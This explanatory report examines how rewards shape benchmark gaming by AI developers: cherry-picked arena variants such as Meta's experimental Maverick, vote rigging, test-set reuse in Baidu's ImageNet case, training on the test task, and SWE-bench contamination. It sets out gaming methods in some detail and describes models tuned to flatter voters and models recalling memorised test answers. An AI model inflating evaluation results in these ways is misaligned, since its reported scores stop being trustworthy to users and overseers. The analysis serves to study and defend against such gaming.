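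The ranking condition used a score-based reward, yet people who were behind still took more risk when they could see their place. A sponsor who pays a fixed amount per benchmark point but also publishes a ranking may therefore see some of the risk-taking that people usually blame on winner-take-all prizes.

Unlike AI developers, who may need months to change direction, participants could change their risk instantly and at no cost. Their results depended only on luck and how much risk they took, so they could not catch up through better work, as a developer might. Taking more risk also raised their expected return, which is not true of every gamble on a leaderboard.

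### When everyone learns who won

The rankings in those experiments were anonymous, whereas AI leaderboards name developers. Lindner and colleagues tested the effect of naming with 864 students and 330 professionals, including those from the earlier experiment. In some sessions, participants knew from the start that the researchers would announce each group's winner, or its loser, to everyone in the room at the end. Pay still depended only on a participant's own wealth.

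When students saw no ranking during the game, they put 92% into the risky asset if they knew the winner would be named, and 74% if nobody would be named. Naming the loser raised the share to 83%, but this increase could be due to chance. When students also saw the ranking during the game, naming the winner added 26 percentage points compared with the ranking alone, and naming the loser added 12. Students who were further behind now also took more risk, by 4.4 points per place.

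Naming had no detectable effect on the professionals, many of whom already took high risks when the ranking was anonymous. Public recognition for first place may therefore be enough to encourage gambling among people who don't habitually compare themselves with rivals. The result for students may not apply to companies, partly because a developer's reputation also suffers when a gamble produces a bad product.

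### Ranks that depend on luck or skill

In the investment game, people's earlier choices affected their rank. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2020) avoided this problem in *Delegated investment decisions and rankings* by assigning ranks at random. They recruited 805 American finance professionals for an online experiment and gave the six members of each group between $31.50 and $54. Everyone saw the ranking, which didn't affect pay. Each participant then chose between a certain $2.25 and a lottery with a 75% chance of gaining $9 and a 25% chance of losing $18. Both options are worth $2.25 on average, but only the lottery could move someone up the ranking.

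Some participants played for themselves, and others played for real clients who had put in their own money. The percentages below follow from the study's regressions.

| Whose money, and how the professional was paid | Top three who chose the lottery | Bottom three who chose the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Own money | 50% | 62% |
| Client's money, same payoff as the client | 50% | 60% |
| The same, with a reminder about the client | 56% | 64% |
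| Client's money with a reminder, fixed pay of $45 | 61% | 60% |

Those in the bottom half gambled more in the first three conditions, even when a client would bear the losses. With fixed pay, the difference disappeared, but only because those in the top half gambled more, so this doesn't show that fixed pay makes people who are behind more careful. The effect of rank with fixed pay also did not differ significantly from its effect in the condition just above it, and the experiment had no condition without a ranking. People in lower places had less money, which could partly explain their choices, although people usually take less risk when they have less.

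Rank may affect risk-taking more when people think they have earned their rank. Krull, Pelster and Steinorth (2022), in *Skill, effort, luck*, found that people in third place took 17.4 percentage points more risk than people in first when the ranking reflected skill or effort, and 11.3 points more when it reflected luck. A benchmark ranking is supposed to reflect skill, so these results suggest that people would react to it more strongly than to randomly assigned ranks.

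Lindner and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Gilpatric (2009) that a fine for finishing last can reduce or even eliminate risk-taking. This fits the caution of the managers of the trailing mutual funds, if they feared dismissal.

### Undermining rivals

Contestants can move up a ranking by pushing others down. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, tested this with people doing real work. Some received a piece rate, a fixed payment for each unit they produced, while others competed in a tournament. Under each pay rule, the researchers compared people who could rate one another's work, and so affect one another's results, with people who could not.

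The tournament led people to work harder only when they couldn't rate each other. When they could, they undermined their competitors more in the tournament than under the piece rate. An earlier version, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), reports that work also tended to be more careless in the tournament, so the gain from competition was even smaller after output was adjusted for an independent auditor's quality ratings.

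Sabotage was easy in this experiment because competitors were also judges. Developers don't judge each other's models on a fixed benchmark with an automatic scoring rule. An arena is more vulnerable to sabotage, since a developer's staff could vote against rival models if they could recognize those models' answers. For benchmarks, the drop in quality is probably more relevant than the sabotage. People produced more of what the tournament counted and took less care over the rest, much like the teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example.

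### Cheating by those who are losing

Schwieren and Weichselbaumer's *Does competition enhance performance or cheating?* (2010) compared a tournament with a piece rate by having people solve mazes on a computer. Participants reported their own scores and could use forbidden help. According to *Does Competition Improve Performance?*, a summary by the group Save Our Schools, a hidden program took a screenshot at every mouse click, so the researchers could see who had cheated and how.

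Poor performers cheated significantly more under competition. Women seemed to react to competition more strongly than men only because the women in the experiment were worse at the mazes on average. Weaker participants were more likely to cheat and cheated in more ways.

Schwieren and Weichselbaumer suggest that people who are losing may cheat to keep a chance of winning or to avoid embarrassment. The motive matters for leaderboards because changing the prizes would not stop people from cheating to avoid embarrassment. Someone far behind in a winner-take-all contest earns no money from a small lie, but may still tell one to save face. Their experiment can't separate these motives. They also didn't assign ability at random, so poor performers may have differed from others in more than their skill at mazes.

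Rankings may encourage dishonesty even when they don't affect pay. Kirchler and colleagues cite an experiment by Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) in which telling people their rank in a real task led to unethical behaviour.

### Piece rates and proportional shares

None of these experiments has a proportional-prize condition. They compare ranking-based rewards with piece rates, with pay for a participant's own investments, or with other ranking-based rewards. Unlike the piece rates in these experiments, a proportional split gives participants a financial reason for sabotage, because a rival's failure increases their own share.

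Suppose two contestants each produce 50 units and share a pool of 100 in proportion to output. If one secretly destroys 10 of the other's units, the saboteur's payment rises from 50 to 55.6. With ten equal contestants, the same act against one rival raises it from 10 to 10.2. Under winner-take-all, the saboteur gains the entire prize if the act decides who comes first, and nothing otherwise. A proportional prize should give every contestant a small reason to sabotage, while winner-take-all should give a large one to those close to the top. No experiment here tests whether people behave that way.

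## Arena records: entering many variants and keeping the best

A developer can enter several versions of a model in an arena, wait for the votes, and keep the version with the highest rating. It loses almost nothing if the versions do poorly. Each rating depends partly on luck, so the highest one is usually too high, even when all the versions are equally good.

### How much luck adds to the best rating

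Suppose a developer enters N equally good variants, and the chance errors in their ratings follow a normal distribution. A single variant's rating is right on average. The better of two ratings is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average, and the best of ten by 1.54. A standard error is the typical size of a chance error, and is about half of a 95% error margin. In rating points, the best variant's rating is too high by these amounts on average:

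| Equal variants | In standard errors | Margin of ±20 | Margin of ±10 | Margin of ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 23 | 11 | 6 |

A margin of ±20 is typical of a model with few votes. The other two margins are those Arena published for its top two models on 18 November 2026. The gain grows slowly with the number of variants and halves when the number of votes quadruples.

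A few rating points matter because the leaderboard is crowded. Hays and colleagues reported that the first-ranked model had a 58% win rate against the twentieth, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, or 3 points per place. A lucky 8 points can therefore be worth two or three places. If two developers have equally good models with equal margins of error, and one enters ten copies while the other enters one, the first developer gets the top rating 10 times out of 11.

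### Private tests before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the main study of whether developers enter many variants and keep the best. Its lead authors disclose that they work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete in the arena. The study combines records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

The public records leave out private tests, in which a developer enters an unreleased model under a code name. To find these models, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles (comparisons between two models) from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They traced 27 private variants to Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the arena's leaderboard for image tasks. The researchers found none from university laboratories. The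 counts are approximate because the models' answers are sometimes wrong.

The researchers couldn't see the private ratings, so they don't know how much Meta gained from testing so many variants. Instead, they ran a small test by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The error margins were about ±21. With margins that wide, identical models differ by 12 points on average, and by 17 or more about a quarter of the time. The gap is therefore ordinary luck, as the arena's organisers pointed out, but a developer that can keep the better rating can still gain from it.

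They also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Two equally good models would end up that far apart by chance only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one version.

### The Maverick that Meta didn't release

Meta launched Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a rating of 1417 for one of the new models, Maverick, and attributed it to an "experimental chat version". Testers then noticed that Meta had released a different version, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

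Three days after the launch, the organisers of the arena, then called LMArena, said that Meta had customised the model to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. Their statement, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), added that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". They also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons.

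The experimental version had ranked second, or fifth with style control, a statistical correction for features such as length and formatting. The organisers then added the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. Luck among 27 variants is unlikely to explain a 30-place gap, so most of the gap probably came from the customisation. It is unclear whether the experimental version was one of the 27.

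Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and attributed the uneven quality users saw to early technical problems. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Using different models in this way also keeps the best result, but by choosing a specialist for each test rather than relying on luck.

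### The organisers' case for private testing

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that luck matters much less than the study suggests. The organisers ran a simulation with their own data and found that the best rating from 50 tests of 3,000 votes each was only about 11 points too high. A rough calculation supports this result. With 3,000 votes and no ties, the standard error is about 6 points, which would make the best of 50 ratings about 14 points too high. Ties reduce the error somewhat.

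The study's simulated gains are much larger. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. These figures can't both be right, and both are far larger than luck in the votes could produce. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the arena's side, explains that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that its result depends almost entirely on how widely the simulated ratings vary.

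The organisers see nothing wrong with choosing a variant that really is better, because they consider helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's purpose. Suppose ten variants differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck adds a standard error of 6 points to their ratings. The top-rated variant will score about 32 points above the average variant, and almost 30 of those points will reflect a real difference. A developer that tests varied models and releases the top-rated one therefore usually gives voters a model they prefer.

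But "better" here means better at winning arena votes. Choosing among 27 variants by arena rating favours the one that best matches the voters' taste. As with Maverick, a model made for that taste can differ greatly from the one that users get.

The organisers also argue that fresh votes remove the effect of luck. After release, new users vote on the model without knowing how it did in the test, so its rating drifts back to the correct level. The speed depends on how many old votes still count. If a rating is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes and those votes are kept, it will be about 7 points too high after 2,000 fresh votes and 1 point too high after 27,000. The bias is therefore largest at launch, when developers advertise their ratings.

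The organisers first replied that they publish only the rating of the model a developer releases, which stops developers from simply reporting their highest test result. Willison objected that the rule still encourages developers to game the system, because they can test dozens of models, release the one with the highest rating, and keep the other results secret. The rule had also failed at least once, in the Maverick case, when the leaderboard included a model that Meta hadn't released.

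### Who knew about the tests

The study accused the arena of an "unstated policy" of letting a few favoured companies test many variants. The organisers answered that the policy had been public since March 2024. The version of the policy from LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, did allow developers to test unreleased models anonymously. Testing would continue until the rating stabilised or the developer withdrew the model, and the developer would get the results privately.

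The organisers also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier wording had left this unclear. Companies that already knew could test several, while others might not have thought to ask.

The organisers have a stronger defence against the charge of favouritism. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they wrote that they try to meet every testing request they have the capacity for. By their count, they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. They say large companies submit more models because those companies develop more.

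### Votes as training data

Private tests also give developers data. When an arena visitor's request goes to a model through the developer's own service, the developer can keep the request. Cohere's share of the requests rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

Some companies' models also appeared far more often than others'. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all battles, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received 29.7%.

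The organisers said the study had undercounted open models, which made up 40.9% by their figures, not 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because the two sides counted different models. The study's figure, 8.9% in its current version, covers only 41 models with fully open-source licences. Adding the 83 other open models gives 38.6%, close to the organisers' number.

The organisers say they show the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use, and that they weight the votes so this doesn't bias the ratings. Their explanation answers the complaint about ratings, but the companies behind those models still collect more data.

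To measure how arena data affects performance, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. All three had the same amount of training, but arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the material. The researchers tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from arena users. Another AI model, GPT-4o, compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The last column below shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

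| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against the same opponent more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while the MMLU score fell slightly. That is a gain of about 200 points on the arena's rating scale, many times what luck can add. The researchers didn't try to optimise the training, and large companies have much more arena data than they had.

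The organisers object that this wasn't a test on the arena, because ArenaHard has a fixed set of requests and no human voters. ArenaHard's rankings match the arena's closely, with a correlation of 98.6%, but that may not hold for a model trained on arena data, which could learn to write answers that score better with GPT-4o than with people. MMLU is also a narrow check on whether the improvement carries over to other uses, since it doesn't measure how helpful a model is in conversation. The experiment gives good reason to think that arena data help a model on arena-like requests, but it can't show how many places the model would gain on the leaderboard.

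A developer with one month's requests already has some of the next month's. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. In their simulation, users' requests shifted from one type of task to another, and retiring one of the four models halfway through changed the final order of all four. A model that stops competing keeps a rating based on the old mix of requests, which also affects its former opponents' ratings.

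### The rules since then

Arena has adopted some of the study's recommendations but not the main one. By October 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers could test several variants before release, "subject to our system's constraints". The policy sets no fixed limit, whereas the study suggested a maximum of three at a time. Arena still shares the results privately and then removes the variants, so the public doesn't learn how the rejected ones did.

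Arena now labels the rating of any model it tested before release "preliminary" until the model has collected enough fresh votes, but the policy doesn't specify how many are enough. The organisers had at first planned to use such a label only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 fresh votes.

Other rules address the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a rating before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks. If the two models differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released one. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena will publish the result. The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* already had nearly the same rules. In both versions,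 Arena also promises a public list of retired models, as the study had recommended.

### Copies pay even without private tests

Publishing every result wouldn't fully solve the problem. Hays and colleagues study an arena in which every entry is public, votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and developers care only about finishing first, either overall or on a narrower leaderboard. A developer can still benefit from entering an identical copy of a model, and Hays and colleagues separate the consequences into two effects.

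The *lottery-ticket effect* is the increase in a developer's chance of winning from entering copies of the same model. Each copy gets its own votes, so each has its own luck, and the developer needs only one of them to finish first. Suppose ten developers each enter one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them enters k copies instead of one, its chance becomes k / (k + 9), which is 18% with two copies, 36% with five and 53% with ten.

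The *new-competitor effect* comes from the votes between the copy and everyone else's models. If each pair of models has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry ranking is the order of total wins. A rival can therefore move above or below the developer's original model depending on how well it happens to do against the copy. This can help or hurt the developer, but Hays and colleagues prove that the effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair.

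Their theorem shows that entering another copy of a model benefits its developer if the model is competitive and there are enough models and enough votes per pair. A model is competitive if it has a real chance of winning leaderboards that matter to its developer, and there is also a real chance that none of the developer's models wins them. Copying a model that has no chance of winning does not help, and a developer that is already sure to win has nothing to gain from another copy.

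The theorem doesn't specify how many votes are enough, and more votes also make it harder for a weaker model to compete. With unlimited votes, a model even slightly worse than the leader has no chance of finishing first. The result therefore applies best to near-ties.

Hays and colleagues estimated the size of the gain by simulating votes, using Arena's published ratings from 1 January 2026 as the models' true qualities. They added one to five copies of each model in turn and recorded the best rank any copy reached. A single copy moved some models up by seven places or more. The gains were largest on boards such as Coding and Expert, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair, and much smaller on the main text board.

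The best models gained almost no places, partly because a model that never falls below third can't move up by more than two. But a developer that cares only about first place would value a move from third to first more than a move from 60th to 50th. Places gained are therefore a poor measure of the incentive in the theorem, which depends on the chance of finishing first.

If all ten developers in the example enter ten copies each, each developer's chance returns to 10%, but the arena now has 100 models to compare. With the same total number of votes, each model gets a tenth as many, and the error margins become about three times as wide.

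### You-Rank-We-Rank

Arena can't easily ban copies, because a developer can make trivial changes to a model and call it new. Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank that works without identifying copies. Each developer submits a ranking of its own models, and the arena calculates ratings from the votes as usual. The arena then gives each model the lowest rating among its own and those of all the models its developer ranked above it. The public leaderboard uses these corrected ratings.

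For example, a developer enters two identical copies, A1 and A2, and ranks A1 higher. A rival's model has a rating of 1505.

| | A1's rating | A2's rating | A2's corrected rating | First place, usual method | First place, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 is lucky | 1510 | 1490 | 1490 | A1 | A1 |
| A2 is lucky | 1490 | 1510 | 1490 | A2 | Rival |

Under the usual method, the developer wins whenever either copy is lucky. The correction requires the developer to name its best copy in advance, and because the copies are identical, it can't know which will be lucky. If it names A1, it wins only when A1 is lucky, as if it had entered A1 alone.

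In the simulations, copies gained almost nothing on average under this rule, although the new-competitor effect still moved some models up by about two places. The rule also made the overall ranking more accurate than the usual method did, because developers usually know something about which of their models are better. This was still true when developers' rankings of their own models contained moderate errors, but when those rankings were very inaccurate, the rule did worse than the usual method.

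Developers may also have a reason to lie about how their models rank. Suppose a company has a closed model that is slightly better than its open-weight model, but cares mostly about winning the open-weight leaderboard. Its open model scores 1495, a rival open model scores 1490, and its closed model has bad luck and scores 1480. If the company has ranked its models honestly, the correction lowers its open model to 1480 and the rival wins, so it would have done better to rank the open model first.

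Hays and colleagues prove that developers do best by being honest if the arena applies the correction separately within each leaderboard. Two models could then appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards, which might confuse users. In another variant, the arena uses a developer's ranking only for models whose error margins overlap, so that a mistaken ranking can't override clear evidence from the votes.

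Real arenas accept new models all the time, which creates a harder problem. A developer could enter one copy of a model, wait for its rating, then add another copy and rank it above the first, repeating this until a copy got a high rating by chance. Hays and colleagues leave this problem to future work. An arena could probably make this strategy harder by limiting how often developers may add models or change their rankings.

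### Changing the votes

A developer or its supporters could also try to influence the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites research by Huang and colleagues (2025) showing that people can work out with little effort which model wrote an anonymous answer and then vote for or against it. It also cites work by Min and colleagues (2025) on raising a model's rank by rigging votes. A small number of votes may be enough to change the order near the top. If a model has 3,000 votes and wins half of them, about 60 extra wins raise its rating by 7 points, the gap between first and second place on 22 November 2026. A few honest votes can also affect the order, as indicated by the title of another paper that Hays and colleagues cite, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2026). Arena limits votes per internet address, tries to detect malicious users and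 blocks bots, but it also tells developers the code names of their models under test, which could make rigging easier.

### Which gains depend on the prize for first place

Proportional rewards would greatly reduce the value of luck if the sponsor pays developers rather than entries. If ten developers have equally good models, and one enters ten copies while the others enter one each, a proportional split among entries gives that developer 53% of the money. This equals its chance of winning under winner-take-all, but the payment is certain, so copying becomes even more attractive to developers who dislike risk.

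Suppose instead that two equally good developers split a prize pool according to the vote shares that their best ratings predict. One enters ten copies of its model and the other enters one, and each rating has a margin of error of ±10 points. The extra copies raise the first developer's share from 50% to about 51%. Under winner-take-all, they would raise its chance of winning the whole prize from 50% to 91%. Splitting the pool also weakens the incentive to rig a close race, since 7 rating points are worth only about 1 percentage point of the votes.

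Rewarding developers for the average rating of their models would remove the advantage of entering many copies and keeping the luckiest score, because lucky and unlucky scores cancel out. Hays and colleagues point out that their results depend on developers caring more about their best model than their average one. But averaging would penalise a company for entering a small, cheap model beside its flagship, and users want to know how small models compare.

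Arena data would still benefit developers under all these rules. In the Cohere experiment, training on it raised the win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, so a developer paid in proportion to its win rate would earn more than twice as much if the arena's voters agreed with GPT-4o. Companies with more data would keep their advantage, and testing many variants would still be worthwhile because it brings in more requests and helps a developer find the variant voters like best. A version like the experimental Maverick would also remain profitable. Style control reduces the reward for pleasing formatting however the prize is divided, but it moved that model only from second place to fifth.

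## Fixed tests: documented tuning, and audits that found little of it

A benchmark with an answer key has no voters, so a developer can't win by pleasing them or by getting a lucky run of votes. Developers can still gain from knowing the test, and they have done so in several ways:

- *Contamination* means that a model's training data include the test questions or their answers.
- *Training on the test task* means preparing a model with questions of the same type, but not the test's own questions.
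- *Test-set reuse* means submitting many versions to a test with hidden answers and using the scores to decide what to keep.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies of flawed benchmarking and found that commercial and competitive pressure often puts record scores ahead of wider concerns. But any reward for a good score gives developers a reason to prepare for a public test. Researchers would have to compare winner-take-all rewards with another kind to show that they in particular are to blame, and almost nobody has. The size of the gain is weaker evidence, because a trick that adds a tenth of a point is worth the trouble only if a tiny lead earns a lot, while a 10-point gain is worthwhile under nearly any reward rule.

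### Baidu's 200 submissions

In 2015, teams competing on ImageNet could submit results at most twice a week to a server that held the hidden answers. That June, ImageNet (2015) announced that a team at the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, including more than 40 times in five days. The limit would have allowed about 48 submissions over that period of under six months.

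The organisers said this helped the team use test scores both to pick the best of many similar models and to decide which methods to develop further. They asked Baidu to stay away from the server and the contest for 12 months.

Picking the luckiest score gains very little on a large test. If a model correctly labels 95% of 100,000 test images, the standard error of its score is 0.07 percentage points, so the best of 200 equally good models would score about 0.19 points too high on average. The gain is smaller if the models are near-copies that make the same mistakes. A sponsor who paid by the point would pay almost nothing for this, but the gain could decide a close race for first place. ImageNet had said in an earlier notice that new results often drew attention from industry and the popular press. The case is therefore consistent with a steep reward for rank, though using the test to choose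 methods could have been rewarded under any rule.

Ren Wu, who led the team, denied cheating. In a statement quoted by AIwire (2015), Wu argued that the limit applied to each person, so a team of five authors could make about 260 submissions. Baidu's review found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit. The company fired Wu, according to VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules*.

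### A leaderboard that ignores tiny gains

Limiting submissions is one defence against test-set reuse. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) instead proposed changing what the leaderboard publishes. It first describes an attack that needs no skill. On a test of yes-or-no questions, an entrant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and answers each question the way most of the kept sets do. On average, the kept sets are right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages.

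By a rough calculation, with 200 random submissions an entrant could score about 55% on a leaderboard that uses 4,000 questions, and with 1,000 about 61%. The entrant would still score 50% on new questions.

Under the Ladder, the leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Suppose the margin is half a percentage point and an entrant's best score is 80.0%. If the next submission scores 80.3%, the leaderboard still shows 80.0%, and the entrant doesn't learn that the submission did better. A submission that scores 80.6% appears as 80.5%, because the Ladder rounds to multiples of the margin.

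An entrant therefore can't climb by collecting a few lucky answers at a time. Most submissions also reveal nothing about which changes to keep, so the attack runs out of information. For k submissions to a test with n questions, and leaving out constants, Blum and Hardt found that the leaderboard's error can grow as follows:

Kaggle's usual method: √(k / n)

Ladder, at most: (log k / n)^(1/3)

Increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the error by 10 under Kaggle's method, but raises the Ladder's limit on error by only about 26%. Organisers may not know what margin to choose, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically, requiring an improvement to exceed one standard error of the difference between the two submissions.

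The Ladder removes the incentive to pass a rival by a small margin, as when an entrant at 79.9% needs one more lucky submission to overtake a leader at 80.0%. But first place is still worth just as much, and in the automatic version two entrants can still finish a few hundredths of a point apart.

The basic method also assumes that each team has one account, which wasn't true of Baidu. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so 30 accounts would require about 30 times as much. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter variant that applies the margin to each place on the leaderboard rather than to each team, so it doesn't matter who owns which account.

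### What audits of Kaggle and ImageNet found

When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the ranking hardly changed. The contestants had overfitted little, meaning their test scores barely overstated how well their models handled new data.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) found little overfitting in most of 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle divides each test into a public part, used for the scores contestants see during the contest, and a private part, used to decide the winner. If contestants overfit, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

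In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap was usually within 2 percentage points and went in either direction about equally often. Five contests had larger gaps, and Roelofs and colleagues found a likely cause in each, such as a split that wasn't random or a test set of only 90 examples. They suggest using at least 10,000 test examples.

They also checked the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting would matter most. In the four largest accuracy contests, the gap was at most about 1 point, and in one of them the top submissions did better on the private part. But statistical tests found larger gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so mild overfitting probably occurred.

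The study includes a rare comparison between rewards. Almost all the large gaps were in contests run for classes, rather than in Kaggle's other contests, most of which paid prize money. If prizes led people to overfit, one would expect the opposite. However, Roelofs and colleagues suspect that class contests had less quality control and smaller tests, which could explain the difference even if prizes had no effect.

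Kaggle's contestants also had no financial reason to overfit, because the prize depended on the private part of the test set. Tuning to the public part could move someone up the leaderboard for only a few weeks. An AI company, by contrast, gets publicity from the same benchmark score it could tune to. The Kaggle results are therefore better evidence that a hidden final test works than that steep rewards are harmless.

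Even when a test is free of serious overfitting, a winner-take-all prize can go to the luckiest of several equally good contestants, because a small error can decide who comes first. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank because chance alone can reorder contestants with nearly equal scores. In the photo-quality contest, Blum and Hardt used the private data to compare the submission with the best public score to the next nine. They could reliably distinguish it from only two of them.

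ImageNet is a harder case for the view that competition for first place ruins benchmarks. Researchers competed on it for years with access to the same test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models stayed almost exactly the same.

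Each extra point on the old test went with more than one extra point on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test, later gains on it should have shrunk on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reusing the old test had not caused the drop in scores.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes several explanations for why reusing a test does so little harm. One is that overfitting is harder on tests with many possible answers, because a random guess is rarely right and its score reveals little. Another comes from Arora and Zhang, who in 2021 asked how much information is needed to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but not the test results. If a short description is enough, the model can't depend on many details of the test. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers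 who keep only clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder to their own work.

### Practising the type of question

Much larger gains are possible without using the test's questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 language models that had not had chat training. Models from after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing by 7 percentage points on MMLU and by 19 on GSM8K, a test of math word problems.

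They then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and the newer models' advantage disappeared. When they gave the practice material only to some of the older models, those models gained a similar advantage over the rest, and training all of them removed it.

Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, normally check which answer a model considers the most likely continuation of the question, without listing the options. Newer models had no clear advantage in that format, but a large gap appeared when the researchers listed the options and asked the models to choose one, as MMLU does. The gap on MMLU disappeared when the options weren't listed. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but they didn't necessarily know more.

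Giving models equal practice changed their leaderboard rank by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, with a maximum of 21, and by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU. Many leaderboard positions had therefore reflected preparation as much as ability.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this preparation as cheating. They compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage and which the organisers let everyone do. Some developers had added question-and-answer material to their training data, and others had chosen their data by checking benchmark results. Both practices can also make a model more useful. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose equal training before the test as a remedy, and Chen and colleagues' tune-before-test is based on that idea.

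These results don't point to winner-take-all rewards in particular, since a gain of 7 or 19 points would be worth having even if a sponsor paid by the point. MMLU, GSM8K, ARC and HellaSwag all counted towards the same public leaderboard, but newer models had a clear advantage only on MMLU and GSM8K. That fits a general change in training material better than an effort to top the leaderboard, although companies also advertised their scores on those two tests more than most others.

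### Answers in the training data

Contamination can be unintentional. SWE-bench, a programming test from 2023, gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source projects and runs hidden tests on the model's fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a more reliable subset of 500 problems that software engineers had checked. Developers began routinely reporting scores on this subset when they launched models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting them and advised other developers to do the same.

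OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model couldn't solve consistently. Of these, 82 (about 59%) had serious flaws. Usually, the hidden tests required something the problem didn't mention, such as a function with a particular name. A model that couldn't guess these requirements would score at most about 84% on the full set. The best score had already risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so better programming could raise it only a little further.

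GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter not stated in the problem and roughly which software version had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the test. All three could reproduce original fixes or exact task wording for some problems, and Gemini needed only a problem's ID.

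Developers train on public code because it makes models better at programming. Their models would have seen some of these fixes even if nobody had cared about the ranking, so the leak comes from using public material for a test. Rewards matter more for what companies do once they know about the leak. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that in 2026 launches OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned memorisation in notes to their coding scores but published the scores anyway. Ganhotra also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

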